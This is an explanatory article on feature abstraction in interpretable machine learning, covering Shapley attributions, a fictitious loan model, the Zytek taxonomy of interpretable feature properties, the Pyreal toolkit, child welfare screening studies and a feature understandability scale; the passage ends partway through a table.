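# Feature abstraction in interpretable machine learning and the risk of false understanding

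## Features, explanations and what it means to understand them

Interpretable machine learning is the part of computer science that tries to make predictive models understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by them. Most of its explanations are statements about features. A feature is an input variable that a model uses, either taken directly from the data or computed from it, such as an applicant's income, a patient's mean heart rate or the number of lecture videos a student watched. An explanation can be no clearer than the features it mentions, so designers often rewrite features for human readers. One way is feature abstraction, which merges several features under a single familiar name, such as "participation" for videos watched and homework attempted. The risk is that a familiar name can make readers think they understand a model when they do not.

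Some models need no separate explanation. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) gives the example of a linear model with few nonzero weights, whose prediction a person can calculate by hand in one pass through the features. For more complicated models, researchers use techniques that explain the model from the outside by comparing its inputs with its outputs. A global explanation summarises the whole model, while a local one covers a single prediction. Features matter in all of these cases. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) concluded from projects with child welfare screeners, clinicians, security analysts and satellite operators that even a plain regression can be impossible to follow if its inputs are obscure.

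### From a table to a prediction

Take a bank that uses a model to give each loan application an approval score between 0 and 1. The bank and all its numbers are fictitious. Its records for three applicants look like this:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 20,000 | 2 | North |
| B | (blank) | 6,000 | 0 | South |
| C | 32,000 | 10,000 | 1 | West |

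Many models cannot use this table as it is. Applicant B's income is missing, so the bank's software fills the gap with a plausible value, here the average income of all past applicants, 40,000. This step is called imputation. The software then rescales the numeric columns, because some models are sensitive to scale, and incomes run to tens of thousands while missed payments are in single digits. It subtracts each column's average and divides by the column's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The standard deviation of income is 16,000, so applicant A's income becomes (60,000 − 40,000) / 16,000 = 1.25. (Debt has an average of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 8,000; for missed payments both are 1.) Region is recorded as a word, which a model cannot multiply by a weight. One-hot encoding replaces it with one yes/no column per region, with 1 in the column for the applicant's own region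 and 0 in the others.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Missed payments | North | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.00 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Zytek and colleagues call features in this final form model-ready. In their example, a public dataset about patches of Roosevelt National Forest, an elevation of 3,179 metres becomes 0.784 and the name of a wilderness area becomes four true/false columns. They define the interpretable feature space as the same information in the form most useful to the people who read the explanation. For applicant A, that might be the first table. Applicant B is harder because an income of 0.00 could belong to an average earner or to someone whose income the bank never learned, and reversing the rescaling gives 40,000 either way. A reader could tell which it was only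 if the imputed value were flagged.

Suppose now that the model is a weighted sum:

score = 0.56 + 0.20 × income − 0.20 × debt − 0.10 × missed payments + 0.04 × North + 0.10 × South + 0.025 × West

For applicant A this comes to 0.56 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.50. The average score over all past applicants is 0.60 if half of them live in the North, a tenth in the South and the rest in the West.

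### What an attribution measures

Applicant A scored 0.10 below average and may ask why. A common answer is a set of attributions, which are numbers for how much each feature moved this one prediction up or down.

| | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Average score | 0.60 |
| Income | +0.25 |
| Debt | −0.25 |
| Missed payments | −0.10 |
| Region: North | +0.02 |
| Region: South | −0.01 |
| Region: West | −0.01 |
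| Applicant A's score | 0.50 |

These are Shapley values. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on it. Imagine revealing the applicant's features one at a time and noting how the expected score changes at each step. The change that income produces may depend on what came before it, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order:

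$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the set of all features, S is a subset that excludes feature i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The bracketed term is the change in expected score when feature i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

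With two features there are only two orderings, so Shapley values can be calculated by hand. Suppose a different loan model uses only income and debt, and its average score is 0.60. The expected score is 0.80 given only applicant A's income and 0.30 given only A's debt, and the model's score given both is 0.60. Income adds 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 if it comes first and 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.25. Debt changes the score by 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30 if it comes first and by 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.25. The two values add up to zero, which is the difference between A's score and the average score.

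The attributions for income and debt are the same as in the weighted sum, but the two models work differently. In the weighted sum, income adds 0.25 whatever the order, because Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models reduces to the weight times the distance from the average (0.20 × 1.25). In the two-feature model, income counts for more once the debt is known. Someone who sees only "+0.25" cannot tell which kind of model produced it.

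The attributions add up exactly to the difference between this score and the baseline. Beyond that, Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that an attribution has meaning only relative to the choices made in computing it. One choice is the baseline. If the bank compared applicant A with past borrowers whose scores averaged 0.75, the attributions would have to total −0.25, even though neither the applicant nor the model had changed. Another is how to treat an unknown feature. To work out v for income alone, the software must assume something about debt. It can draw debts from all applicants, as in the table above, or only from applicants with similar incomes. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent. If high earners tend to borrow more, the second method attributes part of the debt penalty to income.

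A feature's attribution does not measure how much the prediction would change if that feature changed. Missed payments have an attribution of −0.10, but a clean record would have raised the prediction by 0.20, because the attribution compares two missed payments with the average of one. Attributions can mislead further when models are more complicated. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines models that predict heart disease. For one patient, a plot of SHAP values by age sloped upwards among similar patients, but the model's predicted risk for that patient fell as age alone increased. The plot missed part of age's effect because the attributions of the other features also depended on age. The paper shows that such a plot matches the prediction only when the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum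 of separate functions of one feature each. An attribution is also not evidence about causes in the world, because it describes the model's arithmetic, which may rest on a correlation.

Applicant A's three region columns add up to 0.00, but the model does use region, because the same applicant in the South would score 0.06 higher. The total is zero because the North's weight happens to equal the average. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates several meanings of "irrelevant" that people often confuse. A model may ignore a feature everywhere, or only near one input. A feature may have no statistical link with the outcome, or a link that adds nothing once the other features are known, or no causal effect. Region is not irrelevant in any of the senses that a reader would probably infer from "0.00".

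### Two senses of disaggregation

"Disaggregation" can refer to two operations on a feature. One is column splitting, which the bank's software did when it split region into three columns so that the model could compute with it. Column splitting adds no information, and it clutters the explanation, because applicant A now has one number for living in the North and two more for not living in the other two regions.

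For the weighted sum, adding the columns' values gives the value region would have had as a single feature. For other models it generally does not, because one-hot encoding changes the number of players in the game, as Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) point out in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes adding the values as a "common misconception".

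In its other sense, disaggregation means showing people a feature together with its parts or the raw records behind it. A loan officer who sees "missed payments: 2" may want the dates and amounts, which a designer can show underneath. Zytek and colleagues found demand for this among clinicians, for whom some averaged measurements were less interpretable than the original signals. But the records can contain information the model didn't receive. The bank's model received only a count, so a payment missed last month lowered the score as much as one missed four years ago. An officer looking at the dates could easily assume that the recent one was responsible for the lower score.

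### Understanding the feature, the explanation and the model

That officer would have understood the feature but misunderstood the model. People can misunderstand the feature, the explanation or the model. To understand the feature, they need to know whether "missed payments" includes one that arrived a day late, and how many years the bank counts. The most common mistake about the explanation is probably to read −0.10 as a promise about what a clean record would bring. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and distinguished understanding the explanation from understanding the model. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) further divides understanding of the model into understanding why, which concerns a particular output, and objectual understanding, a grasp of how the whole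 system works. Applicant A's attributions bear on the first but offer little towards the second.

Rong and colleagues also distinguish perceived understanding from tested understanding. Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand, usually by rating a statement such as "I understand this decision algorithm". Tested understanding is how well they answer questions whose correct answers the researcher knows. The most prominent test is forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output for a new case. In other tests, they identify which features the model uses, or judge whether raising one feature would raise the prediction.

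Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave a forward simulation test to 200 people. Participants saw curves with a highlighted stretch that was supposed to mark what a simulated AI had relied on. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's classification of 20 more without it. The group whose highlighting had full fidelity, meaning that it accurately described what drove the AI's decisions, averaged 69% correct, where guessing gives 50%. Some participants predicted well but named the wrong pattern when they described what the AI used. Measured understanding therefore depends on the test, and a second test can contradict the first.

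False understanding is either perceived understanding that exceeds tested understanding or confident belief in something the explanation does not show. The first kind is hard to measure because a self-rating of six out of seven and a test score of 69% have no common unit, but researchers can instead ask people how many answers they expect to have right. The second kind can be identified without this comparison. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants saw how much a model relied on each feature overall, then inferred whether a feature had pushed a particular prediction up or down, which the explanation did not show. This is an out-of-scope inference, a conclusion that the explanation cannot support. Psychologists use a related term, the illusion of explanatory depth, for people's tendency to overrate how well they can explain how something works.

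### Who the explanation is for

How much understanding a person needs depends on what they want to do with it. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) distinguishes comprehension (knowing that something is the case) from enabledness (knowing how to do or decide something). Applicant A may comprehend that debt lowered the score without knowing how much of it to pay off.

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) sorted the people with an interest in explanations into developers, theorists, ethicists and users. Users were a very broad group, which at an insurance company included the staff who operate the tool, the director, and the clients whose policies it prices. Zytek and colleagues divided users into decision makers, who use a model's output in their work, and the people affected by those decisions. At the bank, the developer wants the six model-ready columns because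 a fault might be in just one of them. A theorist is interested in how the algorithm works in general. An ethicist might ask whether region is a proxy for ethnicity, and may need the columns or a plainer version, depending on training. The loan officer knows lending, usually has no machine-learning background, and must decide today. Applicant A may know neither lending nor machine learning, and wants to contest the result or do better next time.

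A single document will struggle to serve engineers, decision makers, regulators and end users. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, trace much of the trouble to the point where engineers hand over a model. The engineers supply a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have been transparent. The decision makers want to know how the prediction would change if they took a step available to them, and whether the data are reliable in all conditions. Regulators and auditors also demand formal documentation, which, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), may conflict with the simplicity that end users want.

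European Union law also distinguishes between these readers. Günther and colleagues explain that Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, while Article 86 gives affected people a right, under certain circumstances, to clear and meaningful explanations. Article 13 applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

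The bank must still decide what to print in applicant A's letter. It could list all six columns, or a single line for region. It could combine income and debt into one entry called "finances", or attach the dates of the missed payments. Researchers disagree about how to make that choice. Much of the disagreement is about whether designers should use what they know about features to make explanations easier to read, or whether easier explanations lead readers to believe more than the explanations show.

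## The view that features should be rewritten in the user's terms

Most loan officers would rather read "Region: North" than three columns of ones and zeros. Zytek and colleagues argue more generally that models are only as interpretable as their features. They base this claim on projects with five groups of domain experts who had no background in machine learning. In every project, confusion about the features was a major obstacle to using the model.

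The child welfare project is the strongest evidence, because its explanation should otherwise have been easy to understand. The model was a linear regression, which many researchers regard as interpretable by nature, and people had picked its features by hand and described them in ordinary English. Social workers still got stuck on lines such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE" and could not see what some features, such as those about food aid, had to do with the risk of abuse. The team concluded that most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than the model or the type of explanation. If so, a better explanation algorithm would have changed little, since it would have put more accurate numbers beside the same confusing features.

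Developers rescale, split and combine features because the model requires it or performs better that way, and explanation software then reports its results using those transformed features. Zytek and colleagues argue that transforming features into the user's terms is just as essential when users care more about a child or a patient than about the model.

### Few researchers had defined the term

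Zytek and colleagues reviewed how other researchers used the term "interpretable feature" before proposing anything themselves. They searched 19 leading conferences and journals for papers from 2015 onwards that mentioned both machine learning and "interpretable features" or an equivalent phrase, and found 106. Of these, 49 claimed to produce interpretable features, but only 18 of those gave a concrete definition.

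Thirty of the 106 papers defined or quantified the term, but in different ways. Seven used it for features that people had selected or built, or for similar ones. Four used it for the opposite of the hidden variables that a neural network or a statistical compression method produces, and another four associated it with abstract concepts. The child welfare features would have met the most common definition, since people had selected all of them by hand, but they still confused the people who had to use them.

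Only one paper measured interpretability with users. In that study, 35 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, received the definition and formula of each feature and had to calculate its value for new data. Someone could pass this test without knowing why the feature matters.

The search was for a specific phrase, so it would have missed research on the same problem under another name. Its results are better evidence of how loosely machine-learning researchers used the phrase than of how much anyone knew about the subject.

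### Ten properties in place of one

Zytek and colleagues replace the single word "interpretable" with ten properties that a feature can have or lack. They illustrate these properties with a fictitious model that predicts a car's maximum speed. Its features include horsepower, colour, an engineered variable called x12, and "quality", a composite of other features. The raw data include the miles the car travelled each day.

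| Property | Meaning | A feature that has it | A feature that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Uses only words and codes that the reader knows | Horsepower | x12 |
| Human-worded | Has the phrasing most natural to the reader | Colour | Colour is blue: true |
| Understandable | Refers to something real that the reader can reason about | Horsepower | Normalised horsepower |
| Meaningful | The reader has reason to believe that it is related to the outcome | Horsepower | Colour |
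| Abstract concept | Combines other features into an idea from the reader's field | Quality | Horsepower |
| Trackable | The reader can link it to the raw data behind it | Yearly miles travelled | Quality |
| Simulatable | The reader could recompute it from the raw data | Total miles travelled per year | Yearly miles travelled |
| Predictive | Correlates with the outcome | x12 | Colour |
| Model-compatible | The model accepts it without an error | Horsepower | Colour |
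| Model-ready | Has the exact form that the model takes in | Normalised horsepower | Horsepower |

Some properties imply others. A simulatable feature is always trackable, because nobody can recompute a value without knowing which data it came from. A human-worded feature is always readable, and a model-ready feature is always model-compatible. The reverse does not hold in any of these cases. For example, "yearly miles travelled" is trackable because it plainly comes from the mileage records, but it is not simulatable because it could be a total, an average or a trend.

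Meaningful features are easy to confuse with predictive ones. A feature is predictive if it correlates with the outcome in the data, and meaningful if the reader can see why it would. Colour would predict a car's speed if fast cars happened to come in similar colours, but a buyer would have no reason to expect it to. The child welfare model lowered a child's risk score when both parents' dates of birth were missing. This feature was understandable to screeners, but they could not see why it should reduce the risk.

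Developers want features that are predictive and model-ready, while decision makers and the people affected by their decisions are more likely to need features that are readable, human-worded and understandable. Zytek and colleagues think any reader may need the remaining properties, depending on the task.

The car example also shows a risk that the paper does not spell out. "Quality" has eight of the ten properties, lacking only trackable and simulatable. A reader would find it familiar and plausible but could not find out what went into it.

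### Rewriting the forest data

The public dataset about Roosevelt National Forest shows what rewriting involves in practice. Each row describes a patch of land 30 metres square, and the task is to predict what type of forest covers it. Zytek and colleagues give values for three sample patches. For one of them, the main transforms look like this:

| Transform | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing scaling | Elevation: 0.784 | Elevation: 3,179 metres |
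| Undoing one-hot encoding | Comanche Peak: true; Rawah, Neota and Cache la Poudre: false | Wilderness area: Comanche Peak |
| Semantic binning | Elevation: 3,179 metres | Elevation zone: subalpine |
| Combining numbers | 450 metres from water horizontally, 56 vertically | 453 metres from water |
| Moving up a category hierarchy | One specific soil type | Geologic zone: igneous and metamorphic |
| Forming an abstract concept | Hillshade: 156, 231 and 211 | Light level: high |

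Reversing the scaling loses no information and requires only the constants the software used. The published values imply an average elevation of about 2,959 metres and a standard deviation of 280, so the original elevation is 0.784 × 280 + 2,959, or about 3,179 metres. A designer can undo other mathematical operations in the same way, for example by squaring a feature that a developer had replaced with its square root. Undoing the one-hot encoding also loses no information, and it is even simpler because exactly one of the four columns is true.

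Binning replaces a number with the range it falls in. Software often makes the ranges equally wide, which here would put the patch in a "medium" band from 2,525 to 3,192 metres. Semantic binning uses boundaries that mean something in the reader's field, in this case Colorado's ecological life zones. A forester knows what grows in the subalpine zone but knows nothing in particular about the band from 2,525 to 3,192 metres. Semantic binning still loses some information, because a second patch, at 3,123 metres, is also subalpine and now looks identical to the first.

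How to combine numbers depends on what they measure. The two distances from water are sides of a right-angled triangle, so they combine to √(450² + 56²) = 453 metres. For child welfare, the authors suggest adding the separate counts of referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into one. Categories often already have levels. Every soil type in the forest data belongs to one of eight geologic zones, and the designer can show the soil type or the zone, whichever is more useful.

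Abstract concepts are the rewritten features furthest from the data. The hillshade features measure how brightly the sun lights the patch at 9am, noon and 3pm on the summer solstice. For the first patch they add up to 598, which the paper calls "high". The second patch totals 644 and is also "high", although it gets far more morning light (228 against 156). The paper does not give the cut-off between medium and high, so by its own definition the light level is trackable but not simulatable.

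Designers can make any of these changes before training or only in the explanation. If they make them before training, the model itself uses "subalpine" and the explanation describes what the model used, but the model may be less accurate. In *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models* (Zewe, 2022), Zytek says the team retrained the child welfare model using only features that met its definitions of interpretability, and that the loss of performance was "almost negligible", though the article gives no figure. If designers change only the explanation, the model keeps its accuracy, but somebody has to translate the attributions into the new features. That translation can go wrong, and a broad enough group of features can hide one that the model relies on.

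### From the reader to the explanation

Zytek and colleagues do not lay down a fixed procedure, but their cases and their later software suggest one:

1. Identify who will read the explanation and what they have to decide.
2. List the properties that features need for that reader and that decision.
3. Choose features and transforms that supply those properties. Rewriting can make a feature human-worded, but it cannot make an implausible feature meaningful. That takes a different feature.
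4. Keep a mapping from every rewritten feature back to the model's inputs, so that software can translate the attributions and a developer can investigate a strange one.
5. Show the result to users, and revise it.

The hospital project shows that the choice of features depends heavily on the first two steps. The clinicians were predicting complications of heart surgery and were used to seeing a patient's full records. The researchers concluded that the clinicians needed simulatable features, which meant connecting each feature to the measurements behind it. Child welfare screeners also knew their field well and had no training in machine learning, but their decisions led to a different list of requirements.

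### Child welfare screening

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) had already taken most of these steps with a child protection department in Colorado. The department was introducing a model that used 461 features, including the ages of children and parents, past referrals and court involvement. The model predicted how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years and expressed this as a risk score from 1 to 20. The participants were nineteen social workers and supervisors who decided which reports of possible abuse to investigate.

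The researchers first watched teams work without the model. A team spent five to ten minutes on a case, much of it listing "risk factors" and "protective factors" and weighing them against each other. The researchers then had three teams review past cases with the score but no explanation. Teams tended to disregard the score when it contradicted their own judgement. In interviews afterwards, one team said they "wish we knew how we got to the score". The later taxonomy paper translates these needs into requirements that features be meaningful, understandable and human-worded.

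The researchers designed five screens for the tool and tested it with 12 data scientists and social scientists, then with 13 screeners. The case descriptions were real, with the names changed, but the model used artificial data. Screeners preferred the screen that listed the factors in a case, with a red or blue bar showing the SHAP value of each. They called this list helpful in 91.8% of their case analyses, and no other screen got above 20.5%.

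Most complaints were about how the screen presented the features. The list was too long, and many factors had almost no weight, so the revised version shows ten unless the user asks for more. Age appeared several times, once as a number and again as a series of yes/no columns such as "child is less than 1 year old". One of these columns could have a large effect while the numeric value had none, and a user could change one without the other on the screen for testing "what if" questions. The team merged related columns into single factors and added up their attributions, which is exact here because this model is a weighted sum.

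Screeners also disliked true/false values, and one asked for "a positive statement" instead. The revised tool replaces "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings". The researchers acknowledged that true and false had represented the model's logic most accurately, but they chose wording that screeners could understand quickly. In this case the change lost no information, because both versions mean the same thing.

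Other changes of wording can mislead. To a developer, a "positive contribution" raises the score, but to a screener a higher risk score is bad news, so the tool uses the screeners' own terms, "risk factor" and "protective factor". Those terms suggest that a feature affects the child's actual risk, when an attribution only describes its effect on the model's score. When the tool showed the missing dates of birth with a large blue bar, one screener objected: "I can't imagine is protective." The screener may well have been right. The model had lowered the score because of a pattern in its data, but the tool presented the missing dates as something that protects children.

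The study is good evidence of what confused screeners, but weak evidence that rewriting the features helped them. The researchers relied on what participants reported and did not compare the original wording with the revised wording. Because the data were artificial, they also could not measure whether decisions improved. Measuring trust instead would have been a poor substitute, because the most common reason screeners gave for trusting the model on a case was that its score agreed with their own intuition.

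The evidence that the underlying models can help is better. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, in which some child protection workers saw an algorithm's output when they allocated investigations. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that the algorithm shifted their attention to information that complemented it. But the trial compared having the algorithm with not having it, so it cannot show whether the wording of features matters.

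### Online courses

Rewriting features for online education meant creating ones that nobody had recorded, whereas in child welfare it mostly meant undoing what developers had done for the model. Zytek and colleagues worked with data from massive open online courses, which include hours of video watched, homework attempts, forum posts and grades. Developers might use such data to predict how engaged each student is. Zytek and colleagues report that the most useful features for instructors and course designers were abstract concepts such as "participation" and "achievement" (test grades combined with homework grades).

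Zewe writes that the clinicians, by contrast, wanted to see the original values. The two groups probably differ because they make different decisions. Someone redesigning a course wants to know whether students are taking part at all, and can act on that without knowing which video a student skipped. A clinician is looking for an abnormal stretch in one patient's heart rate, which an average could hide.

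Even in education, the researchers stress that users must be able to find out what a concept contains. A student who watches every video but attempts no homework may get the same participation score as one who does the reverse, though the two probably need different help. The evidence that "participation" worked comes from the group's own experience and earlier research on education. It shows a preference, but the group did not test whether instructors who saw "participation" understood the model's predictions better.

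### Pyreal and the studies of it

Translating explanations by hand takes a lot of code, and a developer must rewrite it for each new transform or explanation algorithm. Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pyreal*, present software that automates the work for tabular data. It moves data between four forms, which the authors illustrate with the location of a block of houses in California:

| Form | Example |
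|---|---|
| Original | Latitude 37.7, longitude −122.5 |
| Model-ready | Neighbourhood is Oceanview: true |
| Algorithm-ready | Neighbourhood: Oceanview |
| Interpretable | Neighbourhood: Oceanview (San Francisco) |

The algorithm-ready form is for the explanation algorithm, which may require a different format from the model. Some algorithms measure a feature's importance by shuffling its values between rows. If they shuffled each yes/no neighbourhood column separately, they would create blocks in two neighbourhoods at once, or in none.

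A developer labels each transform according to whether the model, the explanation algorithm or the reader needs it, and Pyreal works out which ones to apply or undo. Each transform has its own rule for attributions. Undoing scaling changes the displayed value but not the attribution, while undoing one-hot encoding adds up the columns' attributions. A feature that the model never received gets an attribution of zero. Some transforms can't be undone. If the model received only a total, there may be no way to divide its attribution among the parts, so Pyreal reports the attribution for the total. The software accepts almost any model, including those for which adding up the columns' attributions is inexact. The Pyreal paper leaves a formal check of the translated explanations' fidelity to future work.

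They did test whether people liked the results. They recruited 94 people online and showed each of them ten explanations based on SHAP, five in model-ready form and five in rewritten form. Participants rated the usefulness of each explanation from 1 to 5. The average ratings depended on who was rating:

| Participants | Rewritten | Model-ready |
|---|---|---|
| Little experience with data, none in real estate | 3.06 | 2.40 |
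| More experience with data, none in real estate | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Experience in real estate (housing data only) | 2.88 | 2.72 |

Rewriting helped the people it was meant for, although 3.06 is only the middle of the scale. People with more experience of data gave the rewritten versions lower ratings. This may be partly because they did not see the two versions together. When another 20 people saw both side by side, the more experienced chose the rewritten version in 61 of 80 pairs, and the less experienced chose it in 110 of 120.

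In the written comments, one participant asked what "-0.58 bedrooms" could mean. Someone who worked in real estate did not know what "normalised" meant, although the taxonomy paper had marked "normalised horsepower" as human-worded. Whether a feature is human-worded depends on the user, and a developer who checks the properties alone can easily get it wrong.

The researchers also counted seven cases in which people with little data experience questioned the model's reasoning after seeing rewritten explanations, for instance by objecting that income had too much influence on the predicted price. This happened only once with the model-ready versions. The researchers take this as a sign that people understood the model better. That is a reasonable guess, but the study included no questions with a correct answer, so it measured how useful people found the explanations, not how well they understood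 the model. Plain wording also did not prevent mistakes. The instructions explained that each row of the housing data described a whole block, but one estate professional took "number of households" to mean the households in a single home, and another could not see how there could be 190 bedrooms.

The same group has since used Pyreal to help engineers decide when to inspect the brakes of wind turbines, with a model of about 1,400 features. In *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring*, Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) recommend working through "bridges", employees who understand both the field and how it uses machine learning. Bridges help to choose the explanations and try them out first, because the users have little time and often cannot say what kind of explanation would help them. One feature on the turbine screen is the maximum of "WROT_Brk2HyTmp5_sd".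 The paper describes the features as worded for their users, and engineers who work with those sensors every day may well understand the code.

They had come to doubt that laboratory studies could capture real decisions, and planned to track the company's own performance indicators for one to three months after introducing the tool. They were considering indicators such as turbine downtime and the share of alerts that engineers followed up. The paper describes the plan but gives no results. Any improvement would be hard to attribute to the features, since the engineers would be getting the model and the new screens together.

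### Deciding by gist

Users' requests are one reason to rewrite features. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, offers another. It applies fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of memory and decision-making, to the output of machine-learning models. According to the theory, people store what they see in several forms. The verbatim form keeps the exact details, and the gist keeps the essential meaning. People form both in parallel rather than deriving the gist from the details, and they prefer to decide using the least precise form that still distinguishes their options.

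Suppose a model puts the probability that a patient's sore throat is bacterial at 5–10%. Broniatowski would call a list of the model's coefficients and the patient's symptoms an explanation, because it describes how the model arrived at the figure. An interpretation would tell the doctor what the figure means for the decision, which is that antibiotics will almost certainly not help, may have side effects, and breed resistance when used unnecessarily. On this theory, a designer who supplies only the coefficients cannot count on the doctor to work out that meaning.

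Experts rely on gist more than novices do, because they know which distinctions matter. Broniatowski gives the example of programs that classify online behaviour as malicious or harmless, when the two are equally common. One program is right 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%. A novice would pick the first, but an expert sees that it is barely better than tossing a coin, while the second becomes 73.3% accurate if one reverses all its answers. The expert's gist is simpler and more accurate than the numbers, but it comes from knowledge that the numbers do not contain.

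This supports abstracted features up to a point. If people decide by gist, "subalpine" should serve a forester better than 0.784. Broniatowski also finds that people differ in how much they rely on details, and that those with more mathematical skill are readier to use precise figures, which fits the split in the Pyreal ratings. But much of the research behind the theory concerns medical risk, legal judgement and reading, so its application to features is an inference. Readers also form a gist for themselves, whereas a designer chooses a feature's label, so "Light level: high" helps a forester only if the designer's idea of "high" matches the forester's. And since people take in details alongside the gist, the theory is no reason to withhold them. Broniatowski accepts that output that helps end users make meaningful decisions may reveal less about how the system works.

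### One group's experience, and the cost of plausible features

Almost all the direct evidence for this view comes from one research group, which ran the five projects, drew up the taxonomy from them, reviewed the literature, and wrote and evaluated Pyreal. Zytek and colleagues call the taxonomy partial and say it leaves out properties such as whether a feature causes the outcome, whether the people affected could change it, and whether it bears on fairness. Applicant A, who wants to know how to get a loan next time, would care more about whether a feature can be changed than about most of the ten properties in the taxonomy.

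In the group's defence, its projects covered very different fields, and people recruited online made the same complaints about encoded features as social workers in Colorado. This is fairly convincing evidence for undoing scaling and one-hot encoding, which has no downside for the reader. The evidence for using abstract concepts is much weaker, although they change an explanation far more.

A second objection concerns the advice to prefer meaningful features. A feature is meaningful if users already expect it to matter, so a model restricted to such features cannot teach them anything they would not have guessed. Zytek and colleagues themselves warn that the restriction could keep a model from finding unexpected patterns, some of which might reflect real causes and be valuable to science. The small loss of accuracy in the child welfare model does not answer this objection, because a pattern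 can matter a great deal for a few children and have little effect on average accuracy.

Developers could remove the feature for missing dates of birth from the model, but the model would lose whatever predictive information that feature carried. If they kept it in the model but left it out of the explanation, screeners would see a list of sensible factors that did not fully account for the score. The omission would also hide a warning that the model was responding to gaps in the records.

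Broniatowski describes a case where such a surprise was useful. A model of pneumonia patients associated asthma with a lower risk, which no doctor would have expected. This happened because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the model to decide who needed less care would have endangered those patients. The developers could find the mistake because the model's output showed the implausible pattern.

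Zytek and colleagues answer that the properties features should have depend on what users want. People who hope to learn something new about their field may need only understandable features, not meaningful ones. Child welfare screeners trusted their existing process and wanted the model to point out what they had missed. Meaningful features are enough if the screeners missed a fact whose importance they already recognise, such as a fourth referral buried in a long file, but not if they overlooked a kind of risk that nobody in the department knows about.

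## The view that features should be chosen by how well people understand them

A developer can replace a confusing feature instead of rewriting it. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how well people understand each feature before anyone trains a model, so that developers can favour features with high scores. In the paper's example, a rejected loan applicant knows what the bank means if told that their "income" was too low, but learns almost nothing if told that their "character" was too low, even if the explanation is accurate.

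Developers could also apply the scores after training, by leaving obscure features out of the explanation. This would not reduce the model's accuracy, but Rossberg and colleagues point out that the explanation might then omit features that mattered. In their later studies, they apply the scores before training instead, which may reduce accuracy somewhat but allows an explanation to include every feature in the model.

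Researchers had already involved people in choosing models, but at a later stage. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) trained many models that were accurate enough, then timed people as they worked out what a model would predict. They counted a model as more interpretable if people did this faster. Because each model needed its own user study, they used an algorithm to choose which model to test next based on the results so far. This method has the advantage of measuring something people can do, but a person can follow a decision tree branch marked "GTP above 35" in seconds without knowing what GTP is. Scoring how well people understand each feature addresses that gap, and developers can reuse the scores for any number of models with the same data and audience.

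### Building the scale

Rossberg and colleagues define understanding as grasping a concept well enough to explain it to someone else. They adapted many of their first statements from existing questionnaires about explanation quality. They revised the draft with six experts and five laypeople, then asked another 89 people whether the wording was clear. This left 28 statements for people to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

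In August 2025 the researchers recruited 1,440 people online from six English-speaking countries. Each person rated three of nine features from hiring, medicine and lending, such as a personality score, total cholesterol and debt. Every feature received 480 sets of ratings. The researchers used half of these to find the structure of the scale and the other half to check it.

To find the structure, the researchers used exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people answer in similar ways. The analysis gives each statement a loading on each group, a number for how closely it follows that group. The researchers dropped statements that loaded below 0.32 on every group or above 0.32 on two groups at once, and then removed those that repeated each other. They analysed numerical and categorical features separately, since it makes sense to ask whether a cholesterol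 level is high but not whether a type of loan is. Eight statements remained for numerical features and nine for categorical ones, in two groups:

| Group | Numerical features | Categorical features |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and measurement | I understand the units; I can tell a high value from a low one; I know what it measures; I know what it represents; I could easily find a definition | I understand how someone assessed the categories; I understand their order; I understand all the possible values; I could check which category applies; I know what it represents; I need no help to understand it |
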